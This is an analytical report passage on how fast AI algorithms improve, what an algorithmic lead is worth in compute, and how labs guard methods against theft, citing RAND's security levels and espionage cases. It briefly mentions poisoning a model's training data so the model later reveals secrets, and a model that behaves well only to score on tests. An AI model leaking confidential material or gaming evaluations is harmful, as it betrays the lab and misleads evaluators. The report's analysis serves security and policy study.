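Z.AI claims that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size. This would be an example of algorithmic progress, which means getting the same result from less computation. Aschenbrenner estimates that American secrets could be worth 10 to 100 times a rival's compute, which depends on how fast algorithms improve and how many months ahead in algorithms one lab is. Researchers have estimated the rate of improvement from public data, with wide margins of error. The lead in months is harder to estimate because the gap between two labs' models reflects their chips and release dates as well as their methods.

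### Measuring the speed of progress

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by comparing the training compute needed to reach the same score in successive years. If a score takes 90 units of compute one year and 30 the next, algorithms have improved threefold. In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues did this for models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level had halved about every eight months, or fallen roughly threefold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, calls theirs the canonical paper on the subject. The 2024 paper mostly covers the initial training run and does not extend to reasoning models, which appeared later.

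No single test works for long, because models soon get nearly everything on it right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one scale of capability. They assumed that a model's place on it depends on its training compute as follows:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of the training recipe. Estimating k requires models that differ in size but share a recipe, and three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives about 1.77, and e to the power 1.77 is about 6, so the compute needed to reach the same capability fell about sixfold each year. The leading models gained about 0.55 units a year in total, so better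 recipes account for a little over half of the gain, close to what Aschenbrenner assumed.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The first two Llama families implied gains of 5x and 4x a year and the third implied 20x, a difference that Ho and colleagues could not explain. Their full range runs from 1x, which means no progress, to 50x. When they looked at the models with the best recipes instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9x.

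In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures on the company's models going back to 2023. He wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He added that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The largest models may have used more, as a commenter pointed out under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

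Progress may also have sped up since the older estimates. AP (2026) reported in November that an analysis by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. But the apparent speedup depends on the measure. OpenAI's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any later training, has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did before. Its models' capability scores have not shown a matching speedup, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* notes that researchers disagree about why.

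### Doubts about the rates

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that figures such as threefold a year are misleading, and that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of how researchers calculated it. The transformer was more efficient than the designs it replaced, and its advantage grew as models got larger. Suppose it was N times better at the scale of 2018 and 10N times better at the scale of 2025. A lab that adopted it in 2018 and then only bought more chips would appear to have improved its algorithms another tenfold by 2025. Byrnes puts the real gains in the core learning algorithm since the transformer at under tenfold from 2018 to 2026, or about 30% a year.

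Byrnes also doubts Dario Amodei's 2025 guess that algorithmic gains run at fourfold a year. Over seven years that would compound to more than 16,000x, which Byrnes finds unbelievable. This figure overstates what Amodei meant, since he thought the rate had risen from about 1.7x in 2020, but Byrnes doubts that this makes the claim believable. He suspects double-counting. For example, a lab might buy more chips and find that problems connecting them cut the share of their capacity it can use from 60% to 40%. If its engineers then restore the share to 60%, counting that as a 1.5x algorithmic gain while also counting the new chips at full value counts the same improvement twice. Byrnes admits that he has never trained a language model and that Amodei knows far more about it.

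Byrnes checked his view against nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Nanochat cost $73 to train, against about $43,000 for GPT-2, a roughly 600-fold drop in seven years. His rough breakdown is 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from tuning the software to the chips, and 8x from better data. Excluding hardware, the gain is 100x, or a little under twofold a year. Better data is the largest factor, and a thief who took only the method would not get the data.

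Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, takes a milder view of the scale problem. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), he guesses how companies estimate their algorithmic gains. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 3 units of compute, calculates that last year's algorithms would have needed 10 to match it, and reports a gain of about 3.3x. Part of that gain appears only because the run was bigger, so to remove it the company would run this year's algorithms at last year's scale of 1 unit. Last year's algorithms would need 2.5 units to match that result, which makes the gain 2.5x. Davidson thinks the bias is small if companies update their estimates every few months. For a rival with far fewer chips, though, the gain at smaller scale is the relevant one, and the correction could be much larger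 because the rival would be using the method at a much smaller scale.

Other estimates are much higher. MIRI's article estimates that from 2023 to 2025 the compute needed to match an existing level of capability fell 16x to 60x a year. It tracks the model that reached each level with the least compute, so it measures how fast followers catch up, probably with some help from distillation. That makes it the wrong rate for valuing a lead, which is worth less if followers really do catch up with so little compute.

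### From months to multiples

If algorithms improve by a factor of r each year, a lead of L years is equivalent to multiplying the leader's compute by r to the power L, compared with a rival that has none of the discoveries made in that time. The table shows this multiplier for the 2024 and 2025 estimates, and for a rate of twofold a year, which is close to what nanochat suggests.

| Rate of progress | 4-month lead | 7-month lead | 1-year lead | 2-year lead | Lead needed for 10x | Lead needed for 100x |
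|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x a year | 1.3x | 1.5x | 2x | 4x | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3x a year | 1.4x | 1.9x | 3x | 9x | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6x a year | 1.8x | 2.8x | 6x | 36x | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |

DeepSeek matched o1 about four months after its release, and seven months falls within Chhabra's estimate of the whole American lead. A lead of either length is worth less than 3x at these rates. Chhabra guesses that the lead would be 18 months without distillation, which would be worth about 5x at the threefold rate and about 15x at the sixfold rate. The lead could therefore reach Aschenbrenner's lower figure if progress is fast and American labs can stop others from copying their models' answers, but tighter security over methods would not prevent that copying.

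These numbers could be far off in either direction. Over the full range Ho and colleagues give, a seven-month lead could be worth anywhere from no extra compute to almost 10x as much. If the doubling of speed that METR found at Anthropic applied entirely to algorithms, a seven-month lead would now be worth as much as a 14-month lead was before, between 3.6x and 8x the compute.

The same arithmetic can convert a single secret into a rough number of months of progress. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) quotes Amodei as saying that frontier companies regularly find improvements worth about 1.2x, sometimes about 2x and occasionally about 10x. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a 1.2x improvement equals about two months of ordinary progress, a 2x improvement between seven and eight months, and a 10x improvement just over two years. Losing a typical secret therefore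 sets a lab back much less than the table suggests, while losing one of the rare large ones could set it back by more than its current lead.

### What the measured gaps contain

Chinese models can be almost level with American ones on general benchmarks but far behind on a hard specialised test. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June 2026, after an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year (ChinaTechNews, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). In October, China's state-run China Daily put it at around 3% (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). But in July the British and American governments' AI testing institutes gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 a score of 32.2% on hacking tasks, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

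The conversion above also needs the lead in months, not percentages. In July 2026, Stenlund's *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in* put Chinese developers four months behind. Epoch AI's combined index allows a cruder estimate. SCSP's chart shows the best Chinese model about nine points behind in November 2025. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154 that month, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and GPT-6 Astra led with 166 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. At that pace of 12 points in ten months, gaining nine points takes between seven and eight months. For models with downloadable weights, many of them Chinese, Epoch AI describes the lag behind the frontier as roughly constant.

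Even an accurate estimate, in months, of the lag between models would not measure the algorithmic lead, because compute also affects the lag. Suppose a Chinese lab had the same methods as an American one but a tenth of the training compute. With Ho and colleagues' average value of k, it would be 0.168 × ln(10), or about 0.39 units, behind. The frontier moves 0.55 units a year, so that gap equals a little over eight months of progress. The values of k from the three Llama families give between six and ten months. A tenfold difference in training compute could therefore produce the entire measured lag between two labs with identical methods.

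Distillation, by contrast, shortens the lag, by about four months if it cuts the compute a copier needs by a factor of three. A lab that is seven months behind while distilling would then be about 11 months behind without it, because of chips, methods, data and everything else. This is only an illustration, since few of these quantities are known for any real company, but it shows that a seven-month lag is compatible with an algorithmic lead of anywhere from nothing to about a year.

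Release dates also distort estimates of a lead. Anthropic's strongest internal model in November 2026 scored 186.3 on the company's own version of Epoch AI's index, according to 机器之心, while its best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. An internal model from September had already reached 181.8. A comparison of public models in early December would have missed more than two months of Anthropic's progress, as well as any unreleased models from Chinese labs.

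Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. It puts o1 at 4 × 10²⁵, but calls that a speculative guess, which assumes that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o and that the extra training added little. The two models had similar scores on mathematics and science. Taken at face value, these figures make DeepSeek's methods ten times as efficient as OpenAI's, equal to about two years of progress at the threefold annual rate, even though DeepSeek was the company catching up.

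Some of that efficiency was real. Josephson notes that DeepSeek's base model took 2.8 million hours of chip time to train, against about 31 million hours on more powerful chips for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. R1's base model was also newer than GPT-4o, and R1 remained far behind o1 on factual recall, so the matching scores don't reflect everything OpenAI gained from its extra compute. Still, it's quite possible that DeepSeek led in training models with less compute while OpenAI led in training them to reason, in which case no single number of months describes the gap.

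### Methods that need a lot of compute

The same method can be worth very different amounts to different labs. Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, and his colleagues divided advances into two kinds. Compute-independent advances help both small and large models. Compute-dependent advances help only with a lot of compute, and do little for small models or even harm them.

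The researchers tested several advances on a model with 165 million parameters, about a tenth the size of the full GPT-2. For each one, they asked how much extra compute the model would need to predict text equally well without it. Three compute-independent methods together were worth about 3.5x. They could not test the transformer at the scale where it matters most, but from published results they put its value at 10x to 50x for large models. They attribute perhaps 99% of the historical gains to compute-dependent advances, mostly the transformer and its derivatives. They left out post-training methods such as reinforcement learning, so the 99% estimate is of little use for judging the value of a secret like o1's.

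A thief who steals a compute-dependent method gets little from it without a large cluster. A company that has one may gain a lot from stealing even a small secret, because finding such a method takes expensive experiments. One example is the 2022 finding about how to balance model size and training data. According to Byrnes, researchers could establish it only by training many very large models with different settings, and he suspects that getting the balance wrong did little harm until models became huge. Anyone who heard the answer in 2021 could have skipped those runs.

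Davidson argues that discovery needs less compute than this, because researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading lab may now use hundreds of advanced chips, still more than most outsiders can get. Either way, a leak of such a method matters mainly if it reaches one of the few competitors with enough chips to use it.

Other secrets are tied to the owner's hardware. Engineers work hard to fit training software to a particular type of chip and size of cluster, and the techniques they develop lose much of their value on different hardware. Chinese labs often have different chips, so they would need engineers who could redo the work.

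Suppose an American lab has ten times a rival's chips and a secret that triples its effective compute, giving it 30 times the rival's. If the rival steals the secret, its own effective compute triples, but the American lab still has ten times as much. The rival may gain more in research time. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In that model, a lab with equally good staff and a tenth of the compute progresses at about 35% of the leader's speed, so a stolen method would save it roughly three times as many months of research as it would save the leader.

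Kaplan expects that a developer could remain at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in one training run. If he is right, more rivals will have enough compute to use a stolen recipe. He also says compute is perhaps still the most important resource for AI research, because labs need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Limits on chips would then do more to stop a rival from inventing methods than from using stolen ones.

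### Abilities that extra compute did not buy

A multiple of compute works well for describing a method that gets the same result with less compute, but less well for describing a new kind of training. For this reason, Byrnes puts reasoning models, reinforcement learning from human feedback and the ability to handle images in a separate category.

In Kaplan's figures, GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's capability index and o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason, scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than either, meaning it was much better at predicting text, but it scored 137, below o1.

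This can be forced into a compute multiple. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4o stands at 1.77 and o1, at its highest reasoning setting, at 2.28. With k at 0.168, a developer using GPT-4o's recipe would need about 21 times as much compute to close that gap. If GPT-4o took 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train, that comes to more than 8 × 10²⁶, over eight times the level that most of the 2026 Claude models stayed under. The other values of k give multiples from 13 to 70. These figures also assume that models built with the old recipe would have kept improving at that scale, though labs were already running short of text. Some of o1's advantage also came from the extra compute it uses for each answer.

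A secret worth about 20x in compute would be within Aschenbrenner's range. OpenAI had it for less than a year before the launch, and for most of that time in a less developed form. Someone who stole it in early 2024 would have gained far more than they would from a seven-month lead in ordinary efficiency, if they also had a good base model and enough chips for the reinforcement learning.

Anthropic may have needed about a year to get the full benefit of a method that it had, by rumour, rebuilt in two weeks. In late 2026 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 speed-up in the best capability scores came from OpenAI's models alone. Anthropic's models kept improving at their old pace until late 2025, when their improvement sped up by a similar factor of about two. The writer suggests that this was the same gain from large-scale reinforcement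 learning, arriving about a year later. METR instead attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to its use of AI in its own research, and Tadepalli attributes more of it to extra research compute.

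## What it takes to keep a method secret

A rival that steals a good method can skip months of research. A lab that wants to prevent this must decide which attackers to stop and how much inconvenience to accept. The most detailed guide is a study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, published on 20 July 2026, which extends an earlier RAND study on protecting model weights.

The researchers describe the security a lab would probably need to protect a certain secret from a certain kind of attacker. They take no position on whether a lab should do so. They don't estimate what a theft would cost, and they say people disagree strongly about whether general improvements in AI should spread or stay private. Someone who thinks rivals rediscover most methods within weeks could accept all of this and still conclude that the stricter measures aren't worth it.

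### How the researchers built their scale

Twenty experts contributed, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. The researchers also interviewed eight experts individually. For each way of stealing a secret, the experts judged whether attackers with different resources could carry it out and whether a lab's defences could stop it. The researchers turned these yes-or-no judgments into five-point scores, then compared the attackers' scores with the defences' scores to find where a proposed level of security was too weak or stricter than necessary.

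The results are informed opinions that nobody tested by trying to break into a lab. Most of the experts worked in security, and only one specialised in AI research and one in AI safety. The study is therefore probably a better guide to how thieves work than to how much a given measure would slow a research team.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe six properties of a secret. How easily it gets out depends on its size, the number of people who need access, the medium that holds it (such as code, documents or someone's memory) and how much outsiders can observe from the finished product. Its value to a thief depends on its shelf life and its transferability, meaning how well it works on other models and hardware.

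o1's method was a bad secret by most of these measures, because it was short, visible in its effects once OpenAI launched the model, and transferable to other companies' models.

The researchers point out that some of the properties that make methods valuable also make them hard to protect. A simple idea that improves every model is worth more than a fix for one system, and an employee can more easily carry it out of the building. This is only a tendency, but a lab can't assume its most valuable secrets will be bulky enough to protect the way it protects model weights.

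### How secrets get out

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal a secret, in nine categories, ranging from exploiting software flaws to bribing staff and, at the extreme, a military takeover. Thirty-eight come from RAND's earlier work on model weights, and six are new. Five of the new ones involve a person seeing, hearing or remembering something: reading over someone's shoulder, watching an office from outside, watching it from inside, drawing an employee into conversation, and learning from people who have left the company. The sixth is planting material in a model's training data so that the model later reveals secrets.

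Spying of this kind would be only a small step in stealing weights, but it may be enough on its own to steal a method.

The experts thought that even the weakest attackers could use several of the 44 routes, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems, deceptive emails, former employees and tampered open-source software. These routes work mainly because the defender has been careless, and a lab can fix much of this cheaply. RAND's earlier study reported that 57% of employees write passwords on sticky notes, and that about 5 or 6 of every 1,000 code changes uploaded to GitHub contain unprotected credentials or similar secrets.

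The experts worried most about people. They repeatedly mentioned staff who reveal information in casual conversation, in conference talks or at social events. Aschenbrenner said this was happening at San Francisco parties. Technical controls can do little to stop an employee from explaining an idea to a friend.

A lab's own AI tools are a newer risk. An internal coding assistant that can read most of the company's code may reveal details of a restricted project to an employee who isn't supposed to have them. The assistant probably needs access to more of the code to be more useful.

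### The five levels

Each insight security level (ISL) adds to the measures of the levels below it and assumes that the lab also protects its model weights to a suitable standard. The table lists the attacker each level aims to stop and the most that attacker would spend on one operation.

| Level | Attacker | Budget | Main additions | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | One amateur, working for several days | $1,000 | Intrusion detection, private AI models for internal tests | Minimal |
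| ISL2 | One professional hacker, working for several weeks | $10,000 | Need-to-know sharing, encrypted devices, security training, exit procedures | Small |
| ISL3 | Ten professionals working for several months, or an insider | $1 million | Formal compartments, screening and monitoring of staff, a ban on personal devices | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | A hundred specialists with state support, working for a year | $10 million | Isolated networks, shielded rooms, limits on travel and remote work | Likely to reshape how the lab operates |
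| ISL5 | A thousand specialists from a leading state, working for years | $1 billion | Security clearances, work only at approved sites, separate suppliers for each compartment | Security comes before convenience, even when systems fail |

ISL1 and ISL2 consist of ordinary good practice, applied consistently. At ISL2, teams informally limit sensitive research to colleagues who need it. The researchers think many AI companies may already have most of these measures.

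An attacker's budget limits which tools it can use. RAND's earlier study put the price of a "zero-day", a software flaw unknown to the software's maker, at between $10,000 and $2.5 million. A hacker with $10,000 could buy one of the cheapest at most, while a group with $1 million could buy several. A lab can't rely on prompt updates to stop that group, because no update exists for a flaw nobody has reported. This helps explain why ISL3 divides the lab's network into segments, so that an intruder in one can't easily reach the others.

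ISL3 also makes compartments formal. The lab lists the people allowed into each one, has them sign separate non-disclosure agreements, assigns code words and sets up its computers to keep everyone else out. It bans USB drives, restricts copying and screenshots, and runs software that flags unusual behaviour by staff. These measures are needed because a lab can lose a method through a single knowledgeable employee. Research starts to slow down at this level. The researchers consider it achievable, since defence contractors and other heavily regulated firms already work similarly.

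ISL4 is meant to stop a foreign intelligence service's standard operations. The most capable countries can each run more than 100 such operations a year, and spending $10 million on one is modest if Amodei is right that some secrets are worth $100 million. At this level, the lab separates compartments with encryption, requires two people to be present for access to the most sensitive material, and protects rooms with soundproofing and shielding against radio signals. Staff report their relationships and clear their social media posts and publications with the company. The lab can also plant slightly different false details in different places so that it can trace a leak to its source.

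The compartments at ISL4 are mainly meant to limit what a spy on the staff can learn. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that such a person is hard to detect, so they aim to keep any single insider from collecting a complete set of the lab's methods. Aschenbrenner's plan to give the full details to a few closely watched people has a weakness, because each of them would be a very valuable recruit.

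At ISL5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. This is especially awkward in AI, where researchers often have to combine ideas from different areas. Someone working on training data might never learn that a colleague's new way of scoring answers would solve their problem. The ISL5 measures also include travel restrictions and on-site housing. Even with all of these measures, the researchers who describe them say only that a lab "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the strongest states.

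Some measures, such as shielded buildings, a pool of vetted staff and checks on hardware suppliers, take years to prepare. If a lab starts only once it has an important secret, rivals could have the method before the building is ready. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore advise labs that might need ISL3 or higher within the next several years to start preparing now.

### Where the experts disagreed

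The experts agreed that labs need to compartmentalize information and that insiders are a primary risk, and they agreed on most of what belongs in ISL1 and ISL2. They disagreed about soundproofing, shielded facilities and other expensive physical measures. Some people from conventional cybersecurity doubted that these were necessary or worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence community thought them essential against a state. Former intelligence officers may know of attacks that the others have never encountered, but they may also overestimate a threat they have spent their careers on.

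There was also sharp disagreement about security measures that hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture. Few on either side denied that strict security was disruptive or that it was needed against strong attackers. They differed over whether a particular lab's secrets were worth the disruption. That depends a good deal on how soon competitors would find the same methods anyway, which the study does not try to settle.

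### How many people know

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), published that April with *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, estimated how exposed these secrets were. It defined a successful theft as taking one kilobyte, roughly a long paragraph of text, out of the ten most useful kilobytes of a lab's research from the past month. By comparison, it put the weights of a leading model at about two terabytes.

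Dean says a thief has to extract about a million times less data to steal secrets than to steal weights, but by his own figures it is about two billion times less. A lab can protect weights by limiting how fast data leaves its servers, but a connection slow enough to make two terabytes of weights take two months would still carry a one-kilobyte secret in about three milliseconds.

Dean assumed that about 1,000 employees at the leading American company had fairly broad access to its methods, rising to about 2,000 through 2026. He also assumed that 0.5% of them were leaking to China, as spies or under pressure, and that this share would peak at 1% in 2026. That gives about 5 compromised employees at first and 20 at the peak. These are forecasters' assumptions, and nobody has counted actual spies. Dean based the 0.5% on the rough share of spies among the 1,000 most important people on the Manhattan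 Project, which may be a poor guide to a modern company.

Compartments matter because a small group is much less likely to contain a spy. If each person has an independent 0.5% chance of being compromised, the chance that a group of 1,000 contains no spy is under 1%. For a group of 50, it is about 78%, or about 61% if each person's risk is 1%. Halving the 0.5% risk through better vetting would raise the chance of having no spy among 1,000 people only to about 8%. An intelligence service would concentrate on the group of 50, so the gain from a smaller group would be less than calculated here.

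Dean's figure of 1,000 is for people who had access to a good part of the important material, whether they needed it or not. Aschenbrenner guesses that only dozens of people at a lab need the key details. If both are about right, a lab could greatly reduce its exposure without keeping anything from the people who need those details.

Dean also thought a fairly amateur attempt, such as a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner, might succeed in 2025. That would put the labs below ISL2 on RAND's scale. He doubted they would be able to stop a $1 million effort before the end of 2026. RAND's researchers were more optimistic about basic practices, but neither they nor Dean had published an inspection of the labs' defences.

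### Linwei Ding and Google

The best-documented theft of AI secrets took place at Google. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, software engineer Linwei Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. Over the same period, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then began founding another. He told investors he would build an AI supercomputer by adapting Google's designs. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, shortly before leaving the company.

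Ding could take the documents without hacking anything. Prosecutors said he copied them into Apple's Notes app and turned them into PDFs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). His lawyers told the jury that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the 105 documents, and that some carried no confidentiality notice. Need-to-know sharing, which RAND places at ISL2, would have kept most of those employees out. The limits on copying and file transfers at ISL3 might have stopped Ding even if he had needed the documents for his job.

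In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria let the theft convictions stand but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in his ruling, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

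Chhabria sentenced Ding in September to one day less than a year in prison. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). He is appealing. In October the US imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

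Google lost control of confidential files, but there is no public evidence that it lost a training method or that any competitor used what Ding took. The documents covered Google's chips and networking equipment and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. RAND's definition is broad enough to include some of that software know-how, but it is very different from a recipe like o1's. Prosecutors' experts said the files would let someone skip large parts of a design process that had taken Google ten years. Ding's lawyer said Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files.

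### OpenAI's internal walls

After R1 came out, OpenAI tightened its security. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) summarises a Financial Times report, based on unnamed people close to the company, that describes a system OpenAI called "tenting". Only staff cleared for a project could see its code and data or discuss it with the people working on it. OpenAI also introduced fingerprint scans for some areas, cut parts of its infrastructure off from outside networks and vetted staff more closely.

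OpenAI's effort to tighten security began in 2024 and sped up after DeepSeek's release, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it was not responding to any specific incident, The Decoder reported.

OpenAI had already used tenting for o1, so compartmentalization, as well as employees' discretion, may have helped it keep its lead in the months before that launch. Reuters still learned of the project.

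RAND's scale lists fingerprint scans and isolated networks at ISL4, but having them doesn't put OpenAI at that level. A lab reaches a level only when it has nearly all of the measures, and the reports describe only some of them. There is no public evidence that OpenAI lost a method before or after the change, so it's impossible to tell how much the change helped. The change also couldn't stop the distillation that OpenAI complained about.

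### The device in the conference room

In October 2026, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI had found the device on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a television, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The company then installed a camera, which the FBI says filmed the engineer, who had no authority to enter the room, checking behind the television. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026) adds that someone had planted the device about two days before OpenAI found it and that its contents were encrypted.

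The engineer has pleaded not guilty to a single charge of intercepting spoken communications. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), he had worked on OpenAI's product team since July 2025. Prosecutors say the Saudi government first paid for his wife and baby to fly home, and a member of the Saudi military rebooked them after the airline cancelled the flight. His lawyer says the service member is a relative by marriage and the wife left because of a visa problem. The complaint does not state why the engineer wanted the recordings.

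Nobody has shown that OpenAI lost a method. When the case became public, the company said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The statement did not mention conversations, which a hidden microphone would record. Prosecutors later said that he had also uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). Public accounts do not establish whether any of those files described a method.

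If the allegations are true, tenting may have helped but also pushed the attempt elsewhere. An engineer on the product team may have had no access to the most sensitive research, while an executive meeting would be a good place to hear about several projects. A lab can divide its researchers into compartments, but its leaders need to know something about the work in each one. RAND's scale covers eavesdropping on meetings only at ISL4, with soundproof rooms and monitoring for unexplained radio signals. That monitoring could miss a recorder that stores its audio instead of transmitting it.

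### People who change jobs

Employees take what they know to their next job, and laws against theft don't require them to forget it. Dean thought that about 1,000 people at a leading lab could probably reproduce secrets from memory. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' experts judged that even the weakest attackers could use former employees as a route. At ISL2, a lab holds exit interviews, takes back equipment and reminds departing staff of their obligations, but they still leave with what they remember.

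Hiring researchers from competitors is also normal. In mid-2025, Meta hired several who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models. Meta didn't need them to learn the basic method, which DeepSeek had already published. They would also have known which approaches had failed and how OpenAI tuned the ones that worked, but there is no public evidence that they passed on anything confidential. No lab is known to have lost a particular method because a competitor hired someone. Such a loss would be very hard to detect, though, because a good researcher might have had the same idea in the new job.

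Restricting each employee to one part of a training pipeline does more to keep a method secret than contracts do, because an employee who leaves can take only that part. The restriction also makes the job less attractive, which may encourage people to leave.

### What strict security costs

The most immediate effect of secrecy is slower work. One person told the Financial Times that tenting at OpenAI, which limits who can see information about a project, "got very tight – you either had everything or nothing". The company later became more flexible and let people into some projects without showing them others. Teams found it harder to collaborate. Researchers can also repeat another team's failed experiment because nobody was allowed to tell them about it, which wastes time and compute.

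Strict security also limits who can work at a lab. ISL5 requires security clearances, or equivalent checks, for anyone who works on certain secrets. The US generally grants clearances only to citizens, and many researchers at American labs are not citizens. After the cases at Google and OpenAI, a lab might also be tempted to avoid hiring people from certain countries, which would exclude many excellent and honest researchers. Some would presumably join competitors, including ones abroad. Travel limits would put off others, even if they could get a clearance. Restrictions may be putting off researchers in China too, where DeepSeek reportedly made employees hand over their passports, according to The Decoder.

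The effect on safety is harder to judge. Much safety research tests a lab's newest models in many ways, and each new person or experiment with access adds some risk of a leak. Approval procedures can slow every round of testing. At ISL4, the company also reviews what staff publish, which could discourage them from raising concerns in public. From ISL2 upward, RAND's scale includes procedures for reporting misconduct and protecting whistleblowers, but an employee confined to one compartment may not know enough to recognise a problem elsewhere in the lab.

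A lab can keep a method secret and still let outsiders examine the model. An evaluator can test whether a model helps with cyberattacks without knowing how the lab trained it. But an evaluator has to know something about the training to tell whether a model behaves well only because its training rewarded it for looking good on tests. A lab could admit a few vetted outsiders to the relevant compartment, but then more people would know the secret.

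### Why a lab might stop at ISL3

A lab that tightens security alone loses ground to less careful competitors, as Aschenbrenner argued. On RAND's scale, the measures up to ISL3 address criminals, industrial spies and disloyal staff, who threaten the company's own profits. ISL4 and ISL5 mainly address foreign states, and much of the harm from a state's theft would fall on the country rather than on the lab. A company weighing only its own interests could sensibly stop at ISL3, and it might not be able to go much further without government help.

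Dean expected American companies to put little effort into security during 2025. DeepSeek had just shown that openly available models were close behind, so he thought companies would gain more from letting staff share information freely than from restricting it. He expected this to change in 2026, as models began to speed up AI research and a lead became more valuable.

Trade-secret law gives labs a reason to adopt at least the cheaper measures, such as clear labels and access lists, which protect a company's legal claim as well as the information. Ding's lawyers argued that Google's documents did not qualify as trade secrets because the company had not taken reasonable steps to keep them secret, and that nobody seemed to understand its labelling system. The jury convicted him anyway, but a lab with weaker controls might lose such a case.

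### What labs have promised

Labs' public commitments have been clearer about weights than about methods. Anthropic said it raised its security standard in May 2025 to make model weights harder to steal. One measure limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights, which relies on the weights being large. By Dean's figures, the same limit would do almost nothing to protect a method.

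OpenAI's tenting protects methods, but the public knows of it from unnamed people who spoke to a newspaper. A company can loosen an internal practice without announcing it, and OpenAI reportedly adjusted its tenting as staff complained. Until July 2026, there was also no detailed public scale that a lab could use to promise a given level of protection for its methods. For weights, it could cite a level from RAND's 2024 study.

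Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow for a lab to choose different security levels for its weights and its methods. For example, it might aim for the fourth level for its weights and only ISL2 for its methods if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. An outsider therefore can't learn much from a promise about weights about how well a lab guards its research, and would have to ask about each separately.

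## How many months of lead security can add

A lab choosing between ISL2 and ISL4 needs to know how soon a rival would have its methods anyway, and RAND's researchers left that question open. Nobody has measured how long rediscovery takes, and few people know how often thieves succeed. A simple calculation with invented inputs can still illustrate how these two factors combine, and when strict security is worth the slower research.

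### Theft and rediscovery as two clocks

Suppose a lab has a new method working and a rival wants it. The rival might steal the method, which here includes hearing about it from someone inside the lab, or rediscover it through its own research. Assume that theft and rediscovery each have a fixed chance of happening in any month. The lab's lead ends when either one happens.

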